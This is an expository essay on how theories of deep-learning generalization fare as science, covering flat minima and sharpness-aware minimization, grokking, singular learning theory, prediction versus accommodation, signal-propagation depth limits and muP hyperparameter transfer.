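|---|---|
| Training-set size | Most measures were reliable |
| Learning rate | Norm-based measures did best |
| Width or depth | Hard for all measures; some PAC-Bayes measures worked in many settings |

A worst-case standard is strict, since a measure fails if it predicts poorly in even one setting. It suits causal claims, because a cause of generalization should keep its effect when an experimenter changes something else. For someone who only wants to rank networks trained in similar ways, a measure's average performance across settings is more relevant.

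Both studies used convolutional networks on small images. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues tested newer kinds of network, using sharpness measures that rescaling does not affect. They found a clearly positive correlation in some narrow groups of models, such as ResNets (a standard image architecture) trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of techniques for altering the training data. The correlation disappeared when they compared all models together, and within groups it was much lower for vision transformers, a newer architecture. They advise against blanket statements like "flatter minima generalize better," even as claims about correlation.

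Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, similarly found that the link between flatness and generalization depended on which group of networks they compared. They trained three image architectures with and without weight decay, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and a method that seeks flat minima. Among networks trained without any of these techniques, flatter ones had smaller generalization gaps. But networks trained with them were often sharper and also generalized better. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups can vanish or reverse when the groups are pooled.

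Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. In a synthetic task, they moved two classes closer together, which requires a more exact boundary. Sharpness rose, although the networks still classified every new point correctly. This is good evidence that sharpness does not imply memorisation. For the image networks, lower confidence could also explain the sharpness, because regularised networks usually fit their training data less tightly, and the curvature of the classification loss falls towards zero as a network becomes certain of its answers. "Function complexity" is also as vague as "simplicity" until someone measures it separately from sharpness.

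In Lakatos's terms, the invariant measures changed the protective belt of the hypothesis. That change would be progressive if the new measures predicted generalization in networks that nobody had considered when devising them. Petzka and colleagues reported strong correlations for relative flatness, but later results on a wider range of networks were mostly unfavourable to invariant measures.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

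The practical success of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) might look like better evidence, since it involves an intervention. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced this training method in 2021. Instead of minimising the loss at the current weights w, it minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them. Finding that worst point exactly is too slow, so the method takes one step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights:

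w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t) + ρ ∇L(w(t)) / |∇L(w(t))|)

Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimization to reach flat minima, and it often improves test accuracy on images. This supports the flat-minima hypothesis only if flatness caused the improvement.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that flat minima don't always generalize. They studied two-layer ReLU networks, and the result depended on the data and the architecture. For some combinations, they proved that flatness implies generalization. For others, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail too. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions also fail, but the algorithms still generalize. Flatness can't explain how the algorithms avoid the bad solutions in this third group,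 so the algorithms must be doing something besides minimising sharpness.

SAM may improve generalisation in several ways other than by finding flat minima. To a first approximation, the highest loss within a distance ρ is L + ρ|∇L|, so SAM penalises the size of the gradient. This penalty is zero at an exact minimum, however sharp, so it affects the path of training more directly than the curvature where training ends. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion also showed that in diagonal linear networks SAM favours solutions with a small sum of absolute values, so the improvement could come from an implicit bias towards sparse solutions.

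Linear regression shows that flatness can be irrelevant to generalization. The Hessian of the squared loss depends on the inputs but not on the weights, so all exact fits are equally sharp. If an exact fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the sharpness is 5 at the smallest solution, (1, 2), and also at (5, 0). Flatness therefore can't explain why the smallest solution generalizes better than the others.

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, studied convex problems, where every minimum is global. They called a minimum flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within a fixed distance of it. They constructed a problem in which a flat minimum has a large error on new data, however many training examples there are, while a sharp minimum generalizes optimally. An algorithm that follows the gradient at the exact worst nearby point can reach a flat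 minimum and still generalize badly. SAM can end at a sharp minimum and also generalize badly. Ordinary gradient descent generalizes optimally in the same setting.

The researchers built these worst cases on purpose, and the two algorithms fail only when the perturbation distance is large enough. The cases give little information about how often flat minima fail to generalize in trained networks. But they refute the general claim that flatness guarantees generalization, without relying on reparameterization.

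### Flatness and delayed generalization

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Researchers can use this delay to separate causes that normally act together. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), Han and colleagues tracked when flatness and neural collapse appeared relative to generalization. In neural collapse, the last hidden layer responds almost identically to all examples of a class. When they added a penalty that pushed training away from low values of relative flatness, generalization came later, and they concluded that flatness is necessary for it.

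This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because Han and colleagues intervened on flatness. However, their penalty used the proxy for relative flatness, which changes when all class weights shift together. Opazo applied one training step with the penalty to pairs of networks with identical predictions. In 45 paired tests on arithmetic and image models, the penalty pushed the two networks towards different functions when the shift was large, so it acts partly on an arbitrary feature of the weights. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, Opazo found that the penalty substantially and reversibly suppressed generalization, but the evidence that it specifically delayed the improvement that follows memorization was less consistent.

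Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, made the opposite intervention and pushed networks towards flat minima. The task was addition modulo 97 or 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. Small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers. SAM without weight decay produced the flattest solutions, and none of its 180 runs generalized. With weight decay, 99% of 200 runs did. The averages over five runs for one of the settings, addition modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer, show how much depends on the measure:

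| Training | Accuracy on new pairs | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Proxy for relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 31% | 0.0021 | 48.0 |
| SAM only, ρ = 0.01 | 31% | 0.0007 | 8.8 |
| Weight decay only | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |

Flatness was not sufficient, because networks trained with SAM alone were flat by both measures but did not generalize. Harwani also concludes that flatness is not necessary, but the table supports this less well. The networks that generalized were about 26 times as sharp as the unregularised ones by the largest eigenvalue, but rescaling can change that value. They were about five times flatter on average by the proxy, though the runs varied widely. The claim by Han and colleagues that flatness is necessary could still be true for a measure that is properly invariant to rescaling.

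Harwani explains the role of weight decay with two networks that both fit their data exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A memorizing network uses one neuron for each training example and outputs zero for everything else. A generalizing network uses four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers. With d = 10, 100 training examples and Harwani's simplest scaling, the Hessian's trace is 12 for both networks. Weight decay still distinguishes them because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 9,200 for the memorizing network and 16 for the generalizing one. The generalizing network is even sharper as measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, roughly 1 against 0.12, because many examples share each of its neurons.

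SAM helped when weight decay was present. The best combination generalized in about a quarter as many passes through the data as weight decay alone, but it needed about half as much computation because each SAM step takes two gradient computations. Harwani's analysis suggests that memorizing solutions with small weights can be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM. On this view, flatness affects how quickly a network leaves a memorizing solution, and the weight norm determines which solution it reaches next.

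### Sharp minima from larger datasets

If flatness explains generalization, it should also explain why more data helps. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST and compared them using the training loss on the 600 images in the 1% subset. All three networks fitted those images. The network trained on all 60,000 images generalized best, yet it lay in a smaller low-loss region than the network trained on 600.

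Fan and colleagues estimated the size of each region by moving the weights in 500 random directions until the training loss reached 0.1. In a network with a million parameters, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has a volume more than 10⁴³⁰⁰ times as large, so the estimate depends heavily on the few directions that reach farthest. They argue that the differences between the regions are larger than the resulting errors. They also scaled each layer's perturbations, which should reduce the effect of reparameterization but does not guarantee invariance. The pattern also held for CIFAR-10, but not in every case for two smaller problems, one of which was modular arithmetic.

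When Fan and colleagues varied the batch size on a fixed dataset, solutions in larger regions had higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. So the same measure gave opposite trends depending on how the solutions arose. Fan and colleagues argue that training on little data rarely finds the good solutions because they occupy so little volume, and that adding examples shrinks the regions of poor solutions faster, until the good ones are relatively large.

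The description-length argument does not rule out sharp minima that generalize well. Its bound on the error depends on the number of bits per training example, so a network chosen with 60,000 examples can use a hundred times as many bits as one chosen with 600 and have the same guarantee. Sharpness alone cannot rank the two networks by how well they generalize, because it does not account for the number of training examples.

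## Explaining known results and predicting new ones

Most theories of neural networks start from known results. Zhang and colleagues published the random-label experiment in 2016, for instance, and every later account of generalization has had to fit it. Philosophers call it accommodation when a theorist builds a theory to fit a known result. A novel prediction is a result that follows from a theory but that the theorist did not use to build it, even if the result was already known. Philosophers disagree about whether a successful novel prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does.

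### The dispute over prediction and accommodation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

Karl Popper later argued that a successful prediction counts in a theory's favour only if it could easily have failed. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that starlight passing the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the value from a Newtonian calculation, and astronomers could check this during the solar eclipse of 1919. A theory that fits every conceivable observation cannot fail a test, and Popper did not regard such a theory as scientific.

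The psychologist Paul Meehl complained in 1967 that theories in his field ran very little risk of being refuted. They typically predicted only that one group would score higher than another. Two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so a false theory has about an even chance of getting the direction right, and larger samples make it easier to detect the difference and count it as support. The claim that flatter networks generalize better is a similarly weak prediction. A prediction of the exponent of a learning curve is much less likely to be right by chance.

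Popper counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the result when the theorist built the theory. Elie Zahar objected in 1973 that whether the theorist used the result to build the theory matters more than when it was discovered. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, but Einstein did not use this drift to construct general relativity, so by Zahar's criterion it counts as a novel prediction. Douglas and Magnus (2013) report in *State of the field* that philosophers now mostly understand novelty in this sense, and that nobody still defends the view that only novel predictions support a theory.

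John Worrall asked whether a theorist needs a known result to set an adjustable part of the theory. For example, the wave theory of light does not determine the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. These bands support the calculated wavelength if one already accepts the wave theory, but they do not support the wave theory. If the same wavelength then gives the correct pattern for a single slit, that result supports the wave theory too.

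### A Bayesian example

John Maynard Keynes and later Colin Howson denied that it matters whether evidence was known before a theory was proposed. On their view, how strongly evidence supports a theory depends on how probable the theory makes that evidence and how plausible the theory was before taking it into account.

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. Theory A implies outcome 7, and theory B makes all ten equally probable. If outcome 7 occurs, A gave it a probability of 1 and B a probability of 1/10, so the odds of A against B rise tenfold. Someone who thought B ten times as probable as A would now consider them equally probable. Any other outcome would have refuted A, but B is consistent with all ten.

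Theory C has ten settings that each imply a different outcome. After seeing outcome 7, a theorist chooses setting 7, and this version of C fits the result as well as A does. But if A and C each started with a probability of 50%, and C's settings were equally likely, setting 7 started with only 5%. After the experiment, A has a probability of 91% and setting 7 has 9%.

The calculation does not depend on when the theorist chose the setting, so C would also have ended at 9% if the theorist had guessed the setting by luck the day before. The calculation also agrees with Worrall's analysis. The probability of setting 7 among the versions of C has risen from 10% to 100%, but the probability of C as a whole has fallen from 50% to 9%.

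In practice, nobody knows how widely a vague theory, such as "networks prefer simple functions", spreads its probability over the possible results, so how a theorist arrived at a claim can be useful evidence. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodating known data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine one scientist who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and another who uses all the data from the start. If we can inspect both theories and compute their Akaike scores, which penalise adjustable constants, knowing how they were built adds nothing. If we cannot, the successful prediction is evidence that the first scientist did not fit noise.

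Deborah Mayo's standard is the severe test, which a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Some hypotheses built to fit known results pass severe tests. A teacher who averages her students' exam scores builds her claim about the average from those scores, but the claim could hardly fit them if it were false. By contrast, a researcher who tries 40 unrelated measures of generalization at the usual 5% significance level can expect two of them to succeed by chance, so those two would not have passed a severe test.

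### What each account forbids

The kernel limit forbids a great deal. Its formula for the trained network's output, K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y, is linear in the labels Y. If the network's initial output is zero, doubling every training label must therefore double the output at every new input. The diagonal linear network of Woodworth and colleagues obeys this rule only when its initial weights are large. With the single training input (1, 2), these are its outputs at the new input (1, 0):

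| Initialization scale α | Output for label 2 | Output for label 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.138 | 1.43 |

A researcher can run this test without calculating the kernel, but the choice of kernel leaves room for adjustment. If the kernel at initialization gives the wrong outputs, a researcher can compute another from the trained network's gradients, but training has shaped that kernel to fit the labels.

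Mean-field theory predicts that once a network is wide enough, its outputs will not change systematically as the width grows further. If they do change, defenders of the theory can reply that the network was not wide enough. The necessary width differed greatly between tasks in the experiments by Vyas and colleagues, so an experiment can refute the theory only if somebody can calculate that width beforehand.

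Implicit bias, the claim that training selects the exact fit that minimises some norm, rules out almost every other solution only if the theorist names the norm in advance. For example, among the exact fits of w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the sum of squares is smallest at (1, 2), so naming it in advance excludes every other point on the line. If training ended at (3, 1) instead, a theorist who had not named a norm could propose that training minimises w₁² + 6w₂², which is 15 at (3, 1) and 25 at both (1, 2) and (5, 0). Every other point on the line also minimises some norm.

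The compression account rules out a high error in a network with a short description, but it allows a network with a long description to generalize well. Researchers can also adjust the complexity measure, because they choose the code used to describe the network.

Singular learning theory restricts how the posterior can change as data accumulate. A region's free energy is approximately n × loss + λ log n, so a region with both a lower loss and a lower λ than another has the lower free energy at every n. The posterior can therefore move only towards regions with a lower loss and a higher λ. Researchers also look for these moves, called phase transitions, in training runs, which requires assuming that training time plays the role of the number of examples. The theory also does not specify how sudden a change in a finite network must be to count as a transition. If researchers mark the transitions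 after seeing the loss curve, they can easily choose places where the estimated λ also happens to change.

### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Skalse (2023), in the LessWrong post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize because it does not show that they prefer simple functions. Among functions that fit equally well, the posterior favours those with a low λ, but whether these are also simple depends on how the network's parameters determine its function (the parameter-function map).

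Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant 1 is intuitively the simplest. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because its parameters can move in the most directions without changing the function. The model would then be biased toward the most complicated of the five functions.

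The example does not quite work as stated. If the inputs vary enough to tell the five functions apart, λ is 5/2 whichever one is true. Only the multiplicity m differs, with m = 11 for x⁴ and m = 7 for the constant. It enters the free energy as −(m − 1) log log n. This gives x⁴ an advantage, but it grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

A smaller model illustrates Skalse's point correctly. In f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, λ is 2/3 if the true function is x⁴ and 1 if it is the constant 1, because b can move much further from 0 than from 1 before the output changes noticeably. In f(x) = a³x⁴ + b, the values are swapped. Both models can compute the same functions, and the theory applies to both. Since the expected excess error is about λ/n, the first model needs fewer examples to learn x⁴ than to learn the constant, and the reverse is true of the second.

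Patrick Foré replied that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so the theory does take the map into account. He added that λ/n is a real result about generalization, although it concerns Bayesian learners with unlimited data. Daniel Murfet distinguished explaining how a model with surplus parameters can generalize at all from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how generalization is possible, though questions remain, such as how the posterior relates to gradient descent. He agreed that it does not yet explain the success of neural networks, but argued that it reduces the problem to explaining why their λ is low on real data. Skalse accepted this as a statement of the criticism.

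Other defenders called the polynomial model pathological. They argued that its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas a neural network has extra ones where its function is simple. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a line with kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the boundary between them can move without changing the function. Skalse agreed that in neural networks a low λ probably corresponds to a simple function. But this is an additional assumption about networks, and Skalse thinks a bias of the map towards simple functions would explain generalization without the rest of the theory.

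The criticism is right about the general theorems, but λ is still informative because it has a definite value for a given architecture, prior and data distribution. A theorist could make a risky prediction by calculating λ without looking at the test error. Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that such a prediction may still fail for realistic amounts of data, where the theory's approximation errors can be very large in networks with many parameters.

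### Three explanations of grokking

Grokking, or delayed generalization, shows how easily several explanations can fit one known result. Ziming Liu and colleagues attributed the delay to the weight norm. A network that starts with very large weights memorizes its training data quickly, but regularization then takes a long time to shrink the weights enough for the network to generalize. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on tasks other than arithmetic by inflating the initial weights.

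Tanishq Kumar and colleagues explained grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training, in which the network first fits the training data with nearly fixed features that suit the task badly, then generalizes only after those features slowly change. Large initial weights also make training lazier, so the experiments with inflated weights support both explanations without distinguishing between them.

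*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed a third mechanism. The paper uses "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. Even at perfect training accuracy, raising the score of the correct answer lowers the loss, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights this requires. An efficient circuit produces high scores from small weights. Grokking occurs if a network learns a memorizing circuit quickly and a more efficient generalizing circuit slowly, because weight decay then gradually shifts the network from the first to the second.

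To test whether these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues simulated a learner that combines two fixed lookup tables, one memorizing and one generalizing. Test loss fell after a delay when all the conditions held. It never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when the learner strengthened both tables equally fast.

They then considered the number of training examples. Suppose that, to reach a given score, memorizing takes 2 units of squared weight per example, while the general rule takes 3,000 units however many examples there are. Memorizing takes less squared weight below 1,500 examples, and the general rule takes less above that. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 1,500.

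This argument led to two effects that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. In ungrokking, a network that already generalizes returns to memorizing when training continues on fewer examples than the threshold. In semi-grokking, a network trained near the threshold improves late but reaches only middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113:

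| Prediction | Result that would have counted against it | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing needs larger weights as the dataset grows, but the general rule does not | Similar growth for both, or for neither | The predicted difference, with large variation between random starts |
| Ungrokking happens abruptly as the reduced dataset gets smaller | Lasting high accuracy, or a gradual decline | A sharp drop to near-zero test accuracy |
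| Test accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay | Separate curves for different strengths | Nearly identical curves |
| Semi-grokking can occur near the threshold | None, because the theory also allowed one circuit to win outright | At least 6 clear cases in 200 runs |

The weight-decay prediction is the most impressive. Ungrokking on its own resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new data, although here the researchers only removed examples. But the theory also predicts that the threshold does not change with weight decay, a specific result that would be surprising without the theory. The weight-norm and lazy-to-rich explanations offer no obvious reason why a network with small weights and useful features should lose its ability to generalize when some of its training data are removed.

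Semi-grokking is much weaker support for the theory. Varma and colleagues say that their theory does not strictly imply it, so failing to find it would not have refuted the theory. They searched for it with 20 dataset sizes and 10 random starts each, because the efficiency of the circuits varies from run to run. One run settled at 83% test accuracy, but many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalized fully.

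The main difficulty for the circuit efficiency theory is that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a regularizing effect in addition to that of weight decay. Popper called such an added hypothesis ad hoc if it could not be tested independently of the problem it solves. For example, when some substances turned out to gain weight on burning, defenders of the phlogiston theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. The hypothesis about gradient descent would not be ad hoc if someone derived the strength of the extra effect and used it to predict, for example, how long grokking takes without weight decay.

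### Narrow hypotheses and preregistration

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that researchers spend too much effort explaining phenomena such as grokking and double descent one at a time. They distinguish broad explanatory theories, which apply beyond the case that prompted them, from narrow ad hoc hypotheses. To parody the narrow kind, they rounded networks' parameters and counted the prime numbers among them. The count closely followed test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking. A network has so many properties that a long enough search will find one that follows almost any curve, so a good fit to the original data is very weak evidence for a hypothesis.

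They also doubt that grokking matters in practice. It occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and usually weakens as the data grow, and attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. Researchers can produce it with other data by making the initial weights much larger. They think grokking is worth studying for what it teaches about training in general. For example, studying it led one group to discover numerical problems in the softmax function and propose a more stable version.

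Their case against untested, after-the-fact explanations is convincing, but a rare phenomenon can still be a good test of rival theories. Starlight near the sun is visible only during an eclipse, and astronomers used the eclipse of 1919 because Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted that the sun would bend this light by different amounts. Grokking can also help test theories because the network memorizes first and generalizes later. A hypothesis about one phenomenon isn't necessarily ad hoc, either. The circuit efficiency hypothesis is narrow because it assumes that no circuits lie between the memorizing and generalizing ones, which Varma and colleagues do not expect to be true of realistic tasks, but it still led to new predictions that could have failed.

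Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that researchers adopt more practices from the natural sciences, including preregistration. A researcher who preregisters publishes the hypothesis, the experiment and the planned analysis before collecting the data. For theories of neural networks, this would mean choosing the kernel, the norm, the code or the settings for estimating λ in advance, and defining a phase transition before looking for one. Preregistration is useful even to someone who thinks that timing is irrelevant to evidence, because it shows which outcomes the theory allowed. The papers on grokking include no such record, so readers cannot check Varma and colleagues' statement that their predictions came before their experiments.

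Preregistration would be easy to evade. Small networks take little time and compute to train, so a researcher could run the experiment first and register the prediction afterwards. A safer test would have the theorist publish a formula and someone else choose the architecture and dataset.

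## Risky predictions that succeeded or failed

The predictions of ungrokking and of learning curves in kernel regression passed fairly severe tests. Other theorists have predicted how deep a network can be and still train, which hyperparameters suit a network too large to tune, and which image a network will generate from a given noise sample.

### Depth limits from signal propagation

Very deep networks are hard to train, partly because gradients shrink or grow from layer to layer. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how deep a fully connected network can be and still train, for given random starting weights. They tracked how the correlation between an untrained network's responses to two different inputs changed from layer to layer.

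In a very wide network, the correlation in one layer determines the correlation in the next. After many layers it settles at a fixed value c\*, whatever the inputs were. If the starting weights are small, c\* is 1, so all inputs end up looking the same. If the weights are large, c\* is below 1, and even nearly identical inputs end up looking different. In both cases the deep layers no longer carry information about how similar the two inputs were. Near the fixed value, the remaining information shrinks by a constant factor χ per layer, so after l layers it is proportional to

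χˡ = e^(−l/ξ), with ξ = −1/log χ

The depth scale ξ depends on the variances of the initial weights and biases and on the nonlinearity, but not on the data. It becomes infinite at the boundary between the two cases, where χ is 1.

Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesised that a network can train only if its depth is not much larger than ξ. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with weight variances from 1 to 4. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ, by which point the information has shrunk by a factor of about 400. These are the resulting limits for several values of χ:

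| Factor χ per layer | Depth scale ξ | Limit of 6ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 layers | 27 layers |
| 0.9 | 9.5 layers | 57 layers |
| 0.98 | 49.5 layers | 297 layers |
| 1 | infinite | none |

The same boundary appeared on both datasets, with two optimizers and with different training times. Schoenholz and colleagues took the number six from the results and could not explain it, so only the shape of the boundary was a prediction. Earlier researchers had already suggested starting networks near the transition between order and chaos, so finding the deepest trainable networks there was not very surprising. The depth limit for networks that start elsewhere was the new and riskier prediction.

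Dropout was a more severe test. Because dropout switches off random neurons, two copies of the same input drift apart, so no choice of starting weights makes ξ infinite. The theory therefore predicts a depth limit even for tiny amounts of dropout. With 1% of the neurons switched off, the limit in the experiments was about 100 layers. Gradients near the old boundary keep a stable size under dropout, so a theory based on vanishing gradients alone would not have predicted this limit.

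The theory did not cover ReLU or convolutional networks. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) adapts the derivation to ReLU networks with random noise. For 10% dropout, the adapted formula gives a depth scale of about 2.3 layers. Plain ReLU networks with that much dropout should fail to train beyond about 14 layers, if the maximum trainable depth is still about six times the depth scale.

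Schoenholz and colleagues had published a "somewhat bold hypothesis" that the boundary they had found would control many other architectures. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, derived the convolutional case and obtained exactly the same boundary. They then trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST, and the limit of 6ξ again matched the results. The factor of six was an adjustable constant in the first experiment, but the second carried it over from that different architecture, so by Worrall's standard the match supports the theory itself.

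### A convolutional network with 10,000 layers

The boundary condition fixes only the average change in a signal's size, so some components can still grow while others shrink. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by starting with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every signal. In a 4,000-layer network trained on MNIST, accuracy reached 95% after 10,000 steps with orthogonal starting weights, but was below 60% after 90,000 steps with ordinary Gaussian ones.

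In a convolutional network, a filter whose starting weights have the same variance at every position averages neighbouring parts of the image, so after many layers only spatially uniform signals survive. The theory therefore offers a reason why test accuracy fell with depth even when training accuracy was 100%. At 8,192 layers the networks were barely better than fully connected ones. Xiao and colleagues tried five ways of spreading the variance across the filter, from evenly to concentrated at the centre. Accuracy fell fastest for those that damp spatial detail most, as the theory implies.

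Plain networks of 10,000 layers that started with orthogonal weights, and with each filter's weight all at its centre, reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. The number of passes through the data needed for training did not grow with depth. Engineers had previously trained networks of hundreds of layers only by using residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or batch normalization, which rescales the signals during training. Success at 10,000 layers without either technique would have been very unlikely if the calculation were wrong.

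Test accuracy stopped improving once the networks were tens or hundreds of layers deep. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.90% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections probably also improve what a network learns.

These experiments support the theory of wide random networks at initialization, which has no equation for learning. The kernel limit uses the same calculation, because the correlation between two inputs determines the covariance kernel of an infinitely wide network. The kernel limit also implies that features stay fixed during training, which the experiments did not test. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that researchers in this field never define "signal propagation". The objection applies to the phrase more than to the prediction, since ξ has an exact definition.

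### The maximal update parameterization

Training a large language model is too expensive for engineers to try many learning rates on it. They would like to tune a small model and copy the settings, but the best settings usually change with width. A parameterization is a rule for scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width. In 2020, Yang and Hu derived the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which makes every layer learn features as fast as possible without the network becoming unstable.

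Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the scaling with a network of n neurons that has no nonlinearity:

f(x) = (V · U) x

Here x is a single number, U holds the n input weights and V the n output weights. In the standard scaling, each entry of U starts at a size of about 1 and each entry of V at about 1/√n. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error and the input but not on the width. The new output is

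(V · U + θ U · U + θ V · V + θ² U · V) x

The term U · U is a sum of n squares of about 1 each, so it is about n. In a network 100 times as wide, the same step changes the output 100 times as much, and training becomes unstable. Dividing the learning rate by n solves this problem but causes another, because the input weights then hardly affect the output. In μP, the entries of V start at about 1/n, the learning rate for V is proportional to 1/n, and the learning rate for U is proportional to n. With θ = 0.1 and x = 1, one step has these effects on the output:

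| Scaling | Width n | Change from updating V | Change from updating U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Standard, learning rate 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| μP | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| μP | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under μP, both layers contribute equally at every width. As width grows, the network therefore approaches a limit in which it still learns features, and its loss as a function of the learning rate approaches a fixed curve. The best learning rate should then be the same for all sufficiently wide networks. Yang, Hu and colleagues also argue that no other scaling has this property, which makes the prediction riskier.

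Experiments on fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 confirmed the prediction that the best learning rate under μP does not change with width. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, it stayed the same under μP but shifted by about a factor of ten under the standard scaling. In a translation test, settings tuned on a model of 4 million parameters were copied to one of 40 million. Across 25 repeats of the whole search, the median translation score was 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the larger model directly with the same amount of computation. Copying the settings under the standard scaling made training diverge.

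Two larger tests used language models. The first searched 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and copied the chosen settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for published settings. The second test tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search used 7% of the compute of the full training run, and the validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for the same model retrained with its original settings.

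Part of the improvement in the GPT-3 comparison could come from other differences between the models. The retrained model mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic because training had kept diverging. It is still impressive that settings from a model 168 times smaller worked at all.

The theory only partly explains this success. It implies that the best learning rate converges as networks widen, but it does not predict how fast. Transfer is useful only if the best settings converge at a small width, before the loss stops improving, since otherwise the large model would be unnecessary. This happened in the experiments, but Yang, Hu and colleagues call the reason a theoretical puzzle. Their theory also does not cover settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay.

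### Extending the scaling to depth

Yang, Hu and colleagues found that settings also transferred across depth in some transformers, but they had no theory for this. The best starting weight size did not transfer well, and transfer failed in transformers that normalise signals after each layer's addition instead of before it.

*Don't be lazy* (Dey et al., 2025) extended the scaling to depth. A transformer of L layers passes a running signal upwards, and each layer adds to it. During training the layers' changes tend to line up, so for a total change of about 1, each layer must contribute about 1/L. If the network multiplies each layer's output by 1/√L before adding it, that output must change by about 0.1 when L is 100 and by only about 0.01 when L is 10,000. As depth grows, each layer comes to behave like its linear approximation, as in lazy training. Multiplying by 1/L instead lets each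 layer's output change by about 1 at any depth.

Settings can transfer across depth under either multiplier if the learning rate changes accordingly, so successful transfer doesn't show that the layers escape the lazy regime. A difference in performance is more informative. Dey and colleagues reported that the 1/L scaling made training 12% to 34% more compute-efficient than the previous best scaling.

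### Whether the theory was needed

Critics of deep learning theory argue that engineers could have found the width scaling by trial or with simple toy models. A toy model is indeed enough, since the linear network above gives the scaling in a few lines. But that model is itself theory, because it describes how each layer behaves as width grows. The objection therefore undermines the claim that the much heavier mathematics of the *Tensor Programs* papers was necessary, but not the prediction itself.

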